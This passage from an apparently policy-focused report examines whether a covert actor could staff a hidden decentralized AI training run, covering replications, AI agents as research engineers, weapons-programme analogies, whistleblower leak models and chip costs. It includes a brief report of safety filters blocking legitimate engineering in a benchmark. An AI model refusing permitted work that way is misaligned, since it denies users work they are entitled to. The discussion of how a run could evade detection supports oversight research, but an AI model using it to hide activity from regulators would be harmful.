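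The start-ups offer some evidence on how long the switch takes. Prime Intellect was founded in 2024 and trained INTELLECT-1 the same year. The Covenant team announced a 1.2-billion-parameter proof of concept in May 2025, according to TAO Daily's *Covenant AI*. It started the 72-billion-parameter run, the largest well-documented run of its kind, on 12 September and announced the finished model the following March, about ten months after the proof of concept. Except perhaps for Google's, each of these teams began without anyone who had run low-communication training at this size, because almost nobody had.

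These teams already had relevant expertise, though. Max Ryabinin, the lead author of SWARM, co-wrote the INTELLECT-1 report, and four of Covenant's nine authors had invented the optimizer they were about to scale up. Teams that gave up would not have published an author list, so the table includes only those that learned quickly enough. A year is therefore a plausible learning time for a capable team with at least one specialist. It may be too short for ordinary programmers who start alone, and no public run shows how long they would take.

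The number of experienced people would matter more if many actors were recruiting crews at once. One covert run with two experienced leaders needs about 5% of the 42 people in the table. Ten such runs would need almost half, and most of the 42 already work for organisations that want to keep them.

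## How the skill spreads: papers, code, hiring and AI systems

Newcomers to distributed training can read papers, run published code, study records of earlier training runs and hire someone who has done it before. They can now also hand part of the work to AI systems.

### Papers and code

The spread of DiLoCo shows how much competent readers can learn from one paper. The paper came out in November 2023, and by July 2024 Jaghouar, Ong and Hagemann of Prime Intellect had reproduced its main result in *OpenDiLoCo* (2024) and released their code. They copied the paper's settings, including 500 inner steps per round, and trained a model of 150 million parameters with eight learners. Its final perplexity was 13.73, against 13.68 for ordinary training with the same data and computation.

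DiLoCo caught up with ordinary training by about step 64,000 in the Google experiment, but only at the end of the replication, after 88,000 steps. Jaghouar and colleagues suspect that the Google run caught up sooner because it started from a model that had already gone through 24,000 steps of ordinary training. The difference matters to anyone planning a shorter run. After 44,000 steps, the model with eight learners was still well behind ordinary training, and Jaghouar's team judged that four learners would have used the chips better.

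Copying the settings worked less well for a larger model. With 1.1 billion parameters and four learners, 500 inner steps gave a perplexity of 11.14, compared with 10.52 for ordinary training. The researchers think the batch size was responsible. Each learner processed 2,048 sequences of text per step instead of 512, so it got through 1,024,000 sequences between merges instead of 256,000. Cutting the inner steps to 125 restored the original 256,000 and brought perplexity down to 10.76. If they are right, a reader of the Google paper needed to copy the amount of text between merges, and one who copied "500 steps" would have got a worse model without any error message.

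The researchers also trained the larger model across two continents, with eight of Nvidia's H100 chips at each of four sites in Canada, Finland, Texas and Delaware. The links between the sites carried 127 to 935 megabits per second. Each site trained alone for about 67 minutes, then exchanged updates for an average of five minutes, or 6.9% of the time. The chips were busy 90–95% of the time. This run used 500 inner steps, the setting that had produced the weaker model, so it is evidence about keeping chips busy but weak evidence about model quality.

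Three people could do this in eight months partly because others had already done much of the engineering. The short version of their code is 180 lines long and uses PyTorch's standard communication tools. For the run between continents they used Hivemind, an open-source library that lets machines find one another, exchange data over poor connections and drop out without stopping the run.

In the same month, Alexander Long, the founder of Pluralis, wrote in *Decentralized Training Looms* (2024) that low-bandwidth training was "well understood" for small and medium models on reasonably sized machines, and for large models on large machines. He had a start-up to promote, and the largest public DiLoCo model then had 1.1 billion parameters. Twenty months later, the Covenant run supported his claim about large models, but its organisers had to make two corrections that earlier papers offered little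 guidance on.

The organisers' own paper, *Covenant-72B*, gives nearly all the settings that can be stated as numbers, such as the peak inner learning rate, the length of the warm-up and the rate at which the error-feedback store decays. It also describes an approach that didn't work. In theory, each transmitted value needs only about 7.4 bits to mark its position, but encodings close to that limit slowed the system down, so the organisers used 12 bits. They also released checkpoints from the middle of training, which others can study.

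The organisers explain the late cut in the outer learning rate in much less detail. They don't name the metrics that had stopped improving or list the other values and remedies they tried. A later team could copy the new rate of 0.65, but would have to judge for itself whether its own plateau was of the same kind.

### Records of what went wrong

Some developers have published working notes that fill in such gaps. When Meta released OPT-175B in May 2022, it also released its engineers' training logbook, which is more than 100 pages long. The accompanying paper summarizes the hardware trouble in one sentence, reporting at least 35 manual restarts and over 100 machines taken out of service. The logbook shows that replacing a bad machine through the cloud provider could take hours, and that the engineers often got the same machine back, so they wrote their own tests for replacements. They also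 recorded their attempts to rescue the run when the loss shot up, including the attempts that failed.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, published two long guides in 2025. *The Ultra-Scale Playbook* draws on more than 4,000 test runs on up to 512 GPUs to explain how to divide a model among chips. *The Smol Training Playbook* describes the training of SmolLM3, a model with three billion parameters, including the team's mistakes. Early in the main run, the loss curve looked healthy but test scores were disappointing. The team found that its code had used the same random seed for every slice of the model, so slices on different chips began with identical values. It fixed the code and restarted the run.

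An inexperienced team would probably not have suspected the seed, and a finished paper would usually leave the episode out. Anyone who has read the guide can check for the same fault in a minute. Written accounts like this turn tacit knowledge into ordinary knowledge one fault at a time, though they cover only faults that somebody has already met. The OPT and SmolLM3 records also describe training in a single cluster, so they help with broken machines and bad code but not with learners that drift apart between merges.

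### People who move

A newcomer can ask an experienced colleague about a fault that nobody has written down, and companies have used such experience to catch up quickly. Arthur Mensch left Google DeepMind and Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix left Meta to found the French company Mistral in April 2023. All three had already built large models, and Mistral released its first model that September. They had also raised about €105 million, so experience was not their only advantage.

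The low-communication teams also drew on experienced people. Johannes Hagemann, one of the three people behind OpenDiLoCo, had published research in 2023 on dividing large models among chips in a single cluster. Max Ryabinin, who worked on SWARM and INTELLECT-1, had also helped create Hivemind. The two Mila researchers on the Covenant paper kept their academic affiliation, so the skill can also spread through collaboration.

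Hiring spreads skill more slowly than publishing does, because an engineer can join only one team at a time, while any number of teams can download the same code. Employers can slow hiring further with noncompete agreements. Business Insider reported in 2025 that Google DeepMind had barred some of its staff in Britain from joining competitors for up to a year while continuing to pay them. California, where many American AI companies are based, voids almost all such agreements.

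### AI systems as tuners

If AI systems could do the engineering, an actor might need far fewer people. The best public evidence on tuning comes from Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, which describes 153 runs by 18 models in a version of the nanoGPT speedrun. In this public contest, people try to train a small language model (124 million parameters) in as few steps as possible by changing the optimizer and related settings. Each AI agent worked alone, in some cases for more than a week, with eight Nvidia H200 chips and no internet access.

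The agents began with a recipe that took 3,290 steps. The human record, still awaiting confirmation, was 2,600. The best agent, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, reached 2,726 steps, which closed 81.7% of the gap. None of the agents found a fundamentally new method, and almost all of them found the same useful ideas. The stronger agents experimented more carefully. They repeated borderline tests and retried rejected ideas after the rest of the recipe had changed. Weaker agents gave up on an idea after a single noisy run or mistook a crash caused by their own bug for proof that the idea was bad.

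These habits are much of what experience teaches a human engineer. They would also suit the small-model tests a team can use to tune a low-communication run. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes an earlier experiment in which two agents made about 10,000 training runs in two weeks and reached 2,930 steps, beating the human record at the time of 2,990. They used about 14,000 GPU-hours, which would cost only $35,000 at the rental price assumed earlier. But every run trained a tiny model in one location, and Prime Intellect says it has no strong conviction that methods found this way work at scale.

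Progress has been fast, so older results are unreliable. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* set agents 19 tasks based on earlier records in the same contest. Each agent received the previous record's code and sometimes a description of the next improvement, written as pseudocode or in the style of a paper. In 2025, agents often failed to reproduce the improvement even with detailed hints. In April 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found four records that credited an AI agent alongside a human, and judged the agents' contributions "relatively shallow". Three months later, METR warned that such contributions are hard to compare in size with human effort and that successes are more likely to be reported than failures.

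Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a test in which each new model gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make it run as fast as possible while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times faster. Anthropic notes in a footnote that the multiple depends on how much waste the starting code contains and should not be read as a real-world training speed-up. A large cluster running well-tuned software could not go 52 times faster, since Meta's 100,000-GPU system would have been training 44% of the time even without its new recovery software.

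Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) chose a more realistic starting point for their benchmark, *RSIBench-Infra*. They gave seven agent set-ups working official recipes for 20 jobs, on up to 32 chips, and asked the agents to make them faster without changing the results. About two-thirds of the agents' results were more than 10% faster than the recipe. Only four of the jobs involved training, on 8 or 16 GPUs, and the other 16 ran finished models. Three jobs used Huawei's Ascend chips, but none of those involved training, so the benchmark does not show whether an agent could replace the Huawei engineers who helped China Telecom.

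### AI systems as troubleshooters

Finding faults often lacks the clear score that tuning has, and the evidence on it is more mixed. Anthropic describes a routine upgrade that began crashing tens of thousands of training jobs. An engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the cluster. Claude tested one setting at a time, traced the crashes to a debugging option and confirmed a fix in about two hours, work that would normally take two or three days. This is one incident that the company chose to publish, and the crashes made it obvious that something was wrong.

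Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran a more independent test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave Claude Opus 4.8 the central question of each of two unpublished papers, with six days, $3,000 for model usage and a separate GPU budget. The agents did all the engineering without human help, except that the researchers had to patch a bug in the agent software. When four rented GPU machines kept crashing because a system directory was missing, an agent found the cause and fixed it. Nine of the eleven colleagues who answered a question about this beforehand expected the agents to get stuck on errors they could not resolve.

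The research itself was poor. The papers' original authors graded the agents' work and rejected both attempts, one with the lowest possible score. The agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours based on small experiments, and answered criticism by adding caveats instead of changing course. A repeat of one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol had nearly all the same problems. A covert run that repeated a published method would not need original research, so the engineering result matters more for oversight than the rejections. But the agents were bad at abandoning plans that weren't working, which a team has to do when its loss stops improving at step 110,000.

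Anthropic tested this kind of judgement more directly, using 129 moments from real sessions in which a researcher had gone down a wrong path, for example while trying to work out why a training run kept crashing. Claude models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which knew how the session had ended, then compared the proposal with what the researcher had done. It rated Mythos Preview's proposal better 64% of the time. In 127 other moments, where the researcher's next step had been a good one, it rated the models' proposals better only about 20% of the time. An inexperienced team probably takes wrong paths more often, so it may gain more from the advice than an expert team would.

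OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced in September that the company had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI's researchers increasingly use agents to monitor runs and solve technical problems. One team has stopped holding office hours for colleagues with broken experiments, and a main internal help channel has become quieter. However, over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours needed at least one intervention by OpenAI's own researchers, who are good at noticing when an agent has gone wrong.

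Agents may find obscure bugs harder. *DistDebug-Bench* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected 120 real bugs from 11 widely used distributed systems and found "substantial gaps" between what agents can do and what such debugging requires. A common weakness was tunnel vision. To find the torch.sum bug in GPT-4.5's training, engineers had to avoid tunnel vision and suspect a basic function that almost everyone trusts. None of the 120 bugs is described as coming from a training cluster, so the comparison is loose.

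| Evidence | Hardware for training | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's speed-up task | One machine without GPUs, according to Prime Intellect | Anthropic, using fixed checks |
| OpenAI's research tasks | The company's own clusters | An AI classifier at OpenAI |
| Prime Intellect's optimizer contest | 8 GPUs | Prime Intellect, using a fixed test |
| Wu and colleagues' training jobs | 8 or 16 GPUs | The researchers, using an automatic test |
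| Kirgis and colleagues' research projects | A few rented GPUs at a time | Authors of the original papers |

Anthropic and OpenAI reported their own figures, and both companies sell the systems they tested. Prime Intellect published its agents' full records, so outsiders can check them. None of these tests measured whether an AI system could run training across several sites.

Even so, if agents could take over the night shifts and software maintenance from a crew of about ten, three to five people might be enough, and they would need less experience with broken clusters. Their remaining work would be to judge whether a run that looks healthy really is, which is the part agents do worst.

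### A trial in a biology laboratory

The best controlled study of whether AI can teach practical skills to novices comes from biology, and it found little effect. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 153 people with almost no laboratory experience had eight weeks to learn a series of tasks that model how a laboratory produces a virus. Half could use leading AI models as well as the internet, and the rest had only the internet. In the AI group, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

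The trial does not rule out a useful effect. So few people finished that it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks, though not by a statistically significant margin. A later analysis of all the tasks together suggested that AI help made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial also used models from mid-2025, when Anthropic's best system made the training code three times faster, compared with 52 times more recently.

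Software work suits AI help better than laboratory work does. In the trial, a person had to carry out whatever the model suggested, but an agent can edit the training code, run it and read the error message itself. A failed test on a small model takes a few minutes of machine time and leaves a complete record, whereas a contaminated cell culture can set work back by days and may leave no sign of what went wrong. Programmers have also written down far more of their work in forms that a model can learn from. Participants in both groups of the trial rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to see the laboratory work done.

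The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because the hands-on work was not always the hardest part of the trial. Hong and colleagues expected beginners to struggle with cell culture, which depends on sterile technique and recognizing healthy cells, but more than half of the internet group managed it. The AI group struggled with molecular cloning, where the models often suggested wrong DNA sequences or reagents and the novices could not tell. An inexperienced training team could also miss an agent's mistake, such as a plausible number of inner steps that made the merged model 10% worse. Nobody has run a similar trial with novices and a training cluster.

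### Can rules slow the spread?

Governments already restrict some kinds of know-how. The US Export Administration Regulations cover technical information as well as goods, and they treat explaining controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. However, they exempt information that its owner has published without limits on further distribution, and basic research that scientists intend to publish. The papers and public code discussed here seem to qualify for these exemptions. A government also could not recall a repository that thousands of people have already copied.

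Other US rules can require a licence for help given by US persons (American citizens, permanent residents, American companies and anyone in the country), even if nobody hands over controlled technology. In October 2022, the government applied these rules to people supporting advanced chip production in China, and several equipment companies withdrew American staff from Chinese factories within days. In May 2025, the Commerce Department warned that similar restrictions could cover people who help train AI models they know are meant for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in countries such as China.

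Controls on personal help suit this problem better than controls on papers, because experienced colleagues and vendors' engineers provide most of what newcomers cannot find in print. Such controls worked quickly in the chip industry because the factories were known and the employers had legal departments, but someone who helps with a covert run may not know its purpose. Export rules also do little about a domestic team that hides a run from its own government, and much of the expertise is outside the United States, in cities such as London and Montreal.

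Restricting publication itself would do more harm. Start-ups and universities would lose methods they now use openly, while Chinese developers such as ByteDance and China Telecom could keep publishing theirs. Regulators would also lose information. Epoch AI used experiments that Google chose to publish to estimate how much computation a run wastes when it uses many learners. Without those experiments, regulators would have had little basis for judging how large a scattered run could be.

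Companies protecting their own advantage may slow the spread more than governments do. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had begun delaying some generative AI papers by six months. DeepMind still published Decoupled DiLoCo a year later.

AI companies could also refuse help, because the strongest AI systems run on their developers' servers. Such restrictions can seriously disrupt ordinary users' work. In Wu and colleagues' benchmark, the safety filters on Claude Opus 5.5 produced errors in 10 of the 20 jobs, all of them legitimate engineering, and the researchers had to leave those results out. An actor who was refused would also still have other AI systems to use. Kimi K3, whose weights anyone can download, closed 52.2% of the gap in Prime Intellect's contest, behind only Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5. Running it takes substantial hardware, though. Wu and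 colleagues used 32 GPUs.

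## What secrecy does to a team

A team that hides its work can still read any paper and run any published code, but it loses the help that depends on other people knowing what it is doing. Recruitment suffers first, because the team can't advertise and has to approach people one at a time. If it needs ten engineers and one in twenty says yes, the rate assumed earlier for experienced people, it has to approach about 200. The 190 who refuse will have heard something about the project and have no obligation to it. An organisation that already employs the right engineers avoids most of this problem, which favours large companies and states.

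Secrecy also makes it harder to ask for help. An engineer who reports a bug to the maintainers of an open-source library usually has to describe the hardware, the software versions and the size of the job. A covert team can't do that safely, so it will sometimes spend days on a fault that a maintainer could have explained in an hour. It can't easily call in the chip vendor's engineers either.

Secrecy can also keep members of a team from knowing about each other's work. The engineers who traced the torch.sum bug in GPT-4.5's training found that it explained several problems that had seemed unrelated. If each of them had known only about their own part of the run, they might never have compared symptoms.

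In the staffing condition *r* + *t* ≥ *n*, secrecy therefore lowers both *r*, the number of experienced people who would accept the job, and *t*, the number the actor could train in time. The size of the effect is hard to estimate because no covert training run has come to light. The nearest evidence comes from weapons programmes.

### Biological weapons programmes

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biosecurity researcher at George Mason University, interviewed former Soviet and American bioweapons scientists. In *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2012), she concluded that information and expertise did not guarantee success, because results also depended on how a programme organised and managed its people. She found that covert programmes suffered most, since secrecy restricts the flow of knowledge.

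The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 but continued its programme in secret. To limit what any one person knew, the authorities avoided direct links between the programme's parts, and staff then struggled to turn laboratory work into production. *Roundtable, Volume IX, No. 3* (Eden, Egert and colleagues, 2016), a set of reviews of Ouagrham-Gormley's later book, reports that secrecy, rigid planning and political interference led Soviet staff to concentrate on following procedures correctly, and that some faked results. The reviews also describe Iraq's programme, which began with a reasonably strong group of scientists but soon replaced them with party loyalists.

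These programmes had other handicaps besides secrecy, such as fear of punishment and incompetent leaders. The American programme did not have to hide from treaty inspectors and could draw on scientists from leading universities. Yet its veterans told Ouagrham-Gormley that they needed about two decades to understand their materials well enough (Hear This Idea, *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons*). Much of the difficulty therefore came from the work itself.

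Jacques Hymans, a political scientist who reviewed the book in the same roundtable, doubts that the Soviet, Iraqi and South African programmes failed for the same reasons. The Soviet programme achieved a good deal despite its management. Hymans suggests that its size and fragmentation may have helped by sheltering scientists from Moscow, whereas the Iraqis had nowhere to hide from Saddam Hussein. He also notes that South Africa's programme did what its leaders asked, which was to supply weapons for assassinations. If he is right, dividing a programme into many parts can protect skilled staff as well as isolate them.

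### Aum Shinrikyo

The closest case to a criminal organisation in the second actor tier is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that attacked the Tokyo subway with the nerve agent sarin in 1995. It had earlier tried and failed to make biological weapons. Danzig, Sageman and colleagues studied both weapons efforts in *Aum Shinrikyo* (2012), using accounts from senior members, some of them in prison.

Aum Shinrikyo had money and some trained people. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of research into the cult, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that it was willing to spend millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral studies in virology but lacked practical experience with bacteria. When the cult moved its work from Tokyo to Mount Fuji to avoid attention, it lost some of the skill its members had built up, according to Philip Egert's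 review in the roundtable.

Bleek nevertheless thinks that if Aum had solved any one of its problems, others would probably have stopped it. Secrecy was only one of those problems, and nobody can tell from this case how a better-run secret group would have done.

Aum's secrecy did not prevent it from making a chemical agent that killed people, though the results were crude. Richard Danzig, a former US Navy Secretary who led the research, explained the difference between biological and chemical work when he presented the first edition of the report. Growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", he said, whereas a person with the right training can make chemical weapons by following a recipe (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

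Low-communication training has elements of both. A hidden team would miss outside advice most on problems the recipes don't cover, such as a silent fault or a loss that has stopped improving.

### Nuclear weapons design

Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi based their 1995 argument about "uninventing" the bomb partly on interviews with American weapons designers. The designers used computer models but relied on judgement about how far a new design could safely depart from tested ones. New designers learned this judgement slowly, by working beside experienced ones. Ouagrham-Gormley cites research from the mid-1990s, probably this paper, for an estimate that a civilian physicist needs five to ten years to become a weapons physicist.

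MacKenzie and Spinardi also looked at how long later nuclear states took to build their first bomb. If written knowledge were enough, each newcomer should have been faster than the last. But Britain did not test a bomb until 1952, seven years after the United States, even though several British scientists had worked on the American project.

The Nth Country Experiment suggests the opposite. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory asked physicists with new doctorates and no weapons experience to design a nuclear weapon using only unclassified sources. Three people took part, though only two worked on it at any one time. They finished in about two and a half years, and the laboratory judged the design credible.

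The experiment isolated the physicists from the designers next door, much as secrecy would isolate a covert team. They apparently managed without the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi considered so important. But they produced only a paper design, without having to make the materials or build the device. They could also describe tests and receive results from the laboratory, which a truly isolated group could not have done.

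The two findings may be compatible. A small isolated group may be able to work out a basic design, while a reliable and efficient one takes years of apprenticeship. A covert developer would need a level of skill between the two, because a training run can waste a third of its machine time and still produce a working model, but it fails if the model stops learning.

### Where the comparison with software fails

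The differences between software and weapons work mostly help a hidden team. Bacteria behave differently between laboratories, but code that trains a model at one site will usually run at another with the same chips and software. An engineer can copy a working set-up exactly, whereas Aum could not copy the skill it lost when it moved.

Engineers can also practise legally. Nobody needs permission to train a model with 500 million parameters, and small experiments give results within hours. A bioweapons scientist can't practise legally, and a bomb designer can't test a bomb in private. Ouagrham-Gormley recalled that leading Soviet virologists at a new institute needed five years to learn weapons work, even with experienced people training them. The Covenant team took about ten months to go from its proof of concept to the finished model.

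Weapons programmes kept their most useful knowledge secret, but AI developers have published logbooks, code and accounts of their mistakes. A team that can't post a question on a forum may find the answer in the forum's archive, or ask an AI model running on its own machines.

Managers are also harder to deceive about a training run. A Soviet scientist could report a success that nobody checked, but training software records the loss automatically, and a manager can test the model against public benchmarks in an afternoon. Staff could still hide a mistake that made the model slightly worse.

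Two of the handicaps carry over with little change. A hidden team still has to recruit without advertising, and engineers who can't discuss their work across sites will take longer to recognise a fault that affects every site. Because so much of the training recipe is public, a team that already has a specialist would probably finish more slowly and waste more computing. A team without one could fail, because it would have nobody to ask about problems the public recipe doesn't cover.

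### Staff as witnesses

Anyone who works on a covert run could report it. Rahman argues that this risk is greatest when the run is spread across many sites. A small team inside one secure building could in principle train a model in a data centre, but an operation with hundreds of sites needs people to buy, install and maintain hardware at all of them, so the number of people who could report it grows with the number of sites.

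A simple model gives a sense of scale. Let *p* be the chance that one person exposes the project in a given year, and *N* the number of people who know about it. If they act independently, the chance that all of them stay silent is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *N* times, so:

chance of at least one leak in a year = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

With a *p* of 0.1%, the chance of a leak within a year is 1% for ten people and 63% for a thousand. The 190 engineers who turned down a job in the recruiting example would add about a 17% chance of a leak if each was as likely to talk as a staff member, and they might well be more likely to.

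The expression comes from Grimes (2016), *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, which used it to test whether large conspiracies such as a faked moon landing could stay secret. But Grimes treats the result as an average number of leaks per year, *φ*, and calculates the chance of exposure after *t* years as 1 − e^(−*tφ*). For a thousand people with a *p* of 0.1%, this gives 47% in the first year instead of 63%. For ten people it makes almost no difference. Because *φ* can never exceed one, his version gives even a secret shared by a million people at least a 37% chance of surviving its first year, so the simpler expression is more sensible for large groups.

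The value of *p* matters far more than the choice of formula. Grimes estimated it from three American scandals that insiders exposed. For each, he assumed that the chance of exposure had reached at least one half by the time the story came out, and calculated *p* from that.

| Case | People involved (upper estimate) | Years until exposure | Estimated *p* per person per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Security Agency surveillance, which Edward Snowden revealed | 30,000 | 6 | 0.00041% |
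| Tuskegee study, in which doctors left men with syphilis untreated | 6,700 | 25 | 0.00042% |
| Flawed forensic work at the FBI | 500 | 6 | 0.0245% |

The estimates differ by a factor of 60, and the results differ accordingly. The next table uses the simpler expression, and its last two columns are for hypothetical values of *p*.

| People who know | *p* = 0.00041% | *p* = 0.0245% | *p* = 0.1% | *p* = 1% |
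|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.004% | 0.2% | 1% | 10% |
| 100 | 0.04% | 2.4% | 10% | 63% |
| 1,000 | 0.4% | 22% | 63% | Over 99.9% |

Grimes concluded that conspiracies of a thousand or more people quickly become untenable. But by his formula, a conspiracy of a thousand would take about 170 years to reach a 50% chance of exposure at his lowest estimate of the yearly chance that any one person exposes the secret, and about three years at his highest. Any choice between these estimates for a covert training run is a guess.

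His estimates could be wrong in either direction. He counted everyone at the National Security Agency as a conspirator, though far fewer people would have known about the surveillance. If only 3,000 did, *p* would be ten times higher. But all three secrets came out, and a sample that included secrets that had not come out would give a lower figure. His model also covers only leaks from inside, not discovery by police, inspectors or journalists.

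A project's staff also changes. For groups whose size varies, Grimes's *Correction* (2016) replaced the original formula with one under which the total chance of exposure can only rise over time. For a training run, *N* should probably include people who have left, because they still know what they saw.

The model also gives everyone the same *p*, which weakens Rahman's argument somewhat. An engineer who watches the loss curve knows how large the run is. A technician who replaces a power supply may know only that a room contains a few servers, which is not illegal in itself. Suppose a run has ten engineers, each with a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year, and a hundred technicians, each with a 0.01% chance. The chance that someone reports the run is then about 2% a year, twice the risk from the engineers alone. It would be about 10% if the technicians were as likely to report it as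 the engineers.

### Getting staff to report

When *p* is small, the chance of a leak depends almost entirely on *N* multiplied by *p*. Making each person ten times more likely to report a run therefore raises that chance about as much as making the developer employ ten times as many people. Whistleblower schemes are meant to raise *p* by giving staff a safe way to report, protection afterwards and sometimes money.

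*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker et al., 2025) proposes ways for one state to check whether another is complying with a treaty. The state under inspection might punish people who report violations, or block or alter their messages, so the paper suggests that employees visit, in person, a building that the inspecting side has secured. One suggested safeguard is to make every employee's visit equally long, so that longer visits don't reveal who had something to report. Sending every employee would be impractical at the largest firms, such as the chip manufacturer TSMC, which has around 100,000 employees.

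Baker and colleagues also address the problem that a technician may not know whether there is anything to report. In interviews, inspectors could ask employees to check the declarations that concern their own work, or to supply facts that should match them. A technician who maintains 64 chips in a room could notice that an official list shows only 16, even if she doesn't know the size of the training run. The method requires the site to appear in a declaration, so it works better against false declarations than against undeclared sites.

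*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates both whistleblower programmes and interviews as highly feasible within a year, unlike technical measures that need new tools. It recommends neutral locations and guarantees of safety for interviews, asylum for people who report violations, and channels that can withstand intense state surveillance. The feasibility rating applies to setting up these schemes. It does not cover how many people would use them, which determines *p*.

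American law addresses parts of this problem. California's SB 53 forbids developers of the largest models to retaliate against certain employees who report a catastrophic risk or a breach of the law, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. These protections cover staff whose job is to assess or manage serious safety risks, so they would exclude most of the technicians in Rahman's argument. California's general whistleblower law protects employees who report any breach of the law, but it offers no reward.

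The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill that Senator Chuck Grassley and others introduced in May 2025, would protect people who report violations of federal law or serious dangers involving AI. Another bill, the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, would pay people who report illegal exports of AI chips. According to Rahman's 2026 paper, the Senate has passed this second bill. It would help expose a covert run only if someone had exported the chips illegally.

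Existing reward schemes pay informants a share of whatever the government collects. The US Securities and Exchange Commission gives them 10–30% in large cases. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so the same share would be $100,000 to $300,000. That is several years' pay for many technicians, but less than one year's pay for an engineer on the $500,000 salary assumed earlier, who might also lose her career. Larger fines would make larger rewards possible, though a small group might have no money left to pay the fines.

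### Why state programmes are harder to reach

Most of these incentives weaken when the developer is a government. A government can classify the work, which makes reporting it a crime, and it controls the courts that would hear a complaint about retaliation. A reward paid from a fine is worthless if nobody can collect the fine. Asylum helps only people who can leave, and their relatives may have to stay behind. Staff may also not want to report a project they believe serves their country. Foreign inspectors can interview staff only if the state has agreed to admit them, so interviews would not cover a state outside the treaty.

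The Soviet bioweapons programme gives a rough idea of how low *p* can be under these conditions. The programme became illegal in 1975, when the Biological Weapons Convention took effect, but no senior insider exposed it abroad until 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of its institutes, defected to Britain. If about 30,000 people worked on it, a commonly cited figure, Grimes's method gives a *p* of about 0.00017%, less than half his lowest estimate. Western governments had suspected the programme for years before Pasechnik defected, but mainly because of evidence that didn't come from insiders.

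Pasechnik's information still mattered after 14 years because the programme was still running. A training run on 1,024 chips would reach the European threshold in about eight months, so even an informant who came forward much sooner than Pasechnik did might do so only after the model existed.

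## Chips, money or people: what stops each kind of actor

A shortage of engineers stops an actor only if it could pay for the run and obtain the chips. Many lower-tier actors could not do both, so the first step is to estimate the cost of a run.

### The price of a run

The simplest case is an ordinary run at a single site, on rented chips. Its computing bill is:

cost = FLOP in the run ÷ (useful FLOP per chip per second × 3,600) × rent per chip-hour

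If the chips are Nvidia H100s that each do 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of their top speed in 16-bit arithmetic, one GPU-hour delivers 1.44 × 10^18 FLOP and a run of 10^25 FLOP takes about 6.9 million GPU-hours. The assumed speed is a little lower than that of the Meta chips behind the earlier figure of 6.2 million GPU-hours for the European threshold, because a less experienced team would probably get less out of its machines. The assumed rent is $2.50 per GPU-hour.

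H100 rents have changed a lot in the past year. One-year contracts rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). 정's Korean news article *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026) gives $3.28 on the trading platform Ornn in early September, up 22% from a month before. For mid-October, EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives $2.74 for completed rentals and a median of $3.53 for advertised ones. Prices in China may be lower. Shanghai Metals Market's *H100 highest price in the Yangtze River Delta rises again* gives a top rate around Shanghai of 14.76 yuan, or about $2.10 at seven yuan to the dollar.

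| Size of run | GPU-hours | At $2.50 | At $2.74 | At $3.53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 FLOP | 0.69 million | $1.7 million | $1.9 million | $2.5 million |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | $17 million | $19 million | $25 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | $174 million | $190 million | $245 million |

Ten engineers at the salary assumed earlier, $500,000, cost $5 million a year. If chips rent for $2.50 an hour, that is more than the computing bill for any run smaller than about 3 × 10^24 FLOP. Staff make up about three-quarters of the combined bill at 10^24 FLOP, a little over a fifth at 10^25, and about 3% at 10^26. A run of 10^26 FLOP would surely need more than ten people, but even a hundred would add only $50 million to the $174 million for chips. At the advertised October rent, staff and chips cost the same at about 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

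These totals are minimums. They leave out trial runs, storage, data preparation, and any training lost to failures. They also assume a single site. Epoch AI estimates that eight learners waste a third of the computing power, which by itself would raise the bill at the European threshold from $17 million to about $26 million.

### What the price leaves out

In early 2026, it was doubtful whether buyers could get even chips at the quoted price. SemiAnalysis tried to find 64 H100s or H200s, and half the providers it asked had sold out. Customers had already booked all the capacity due to open before August or September. Sixty-four H100s running for a year would deliver about 8 × 10^23 FLOP, while reaching the European threshold in a year takes about 800 H100s. SemiAnalysis sells market data and helps clients find chips, so it benefits from talk of scarcity, but the other price series have also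 risen. The shortage is not absolute, since 34 providers were advertising H100s in October.

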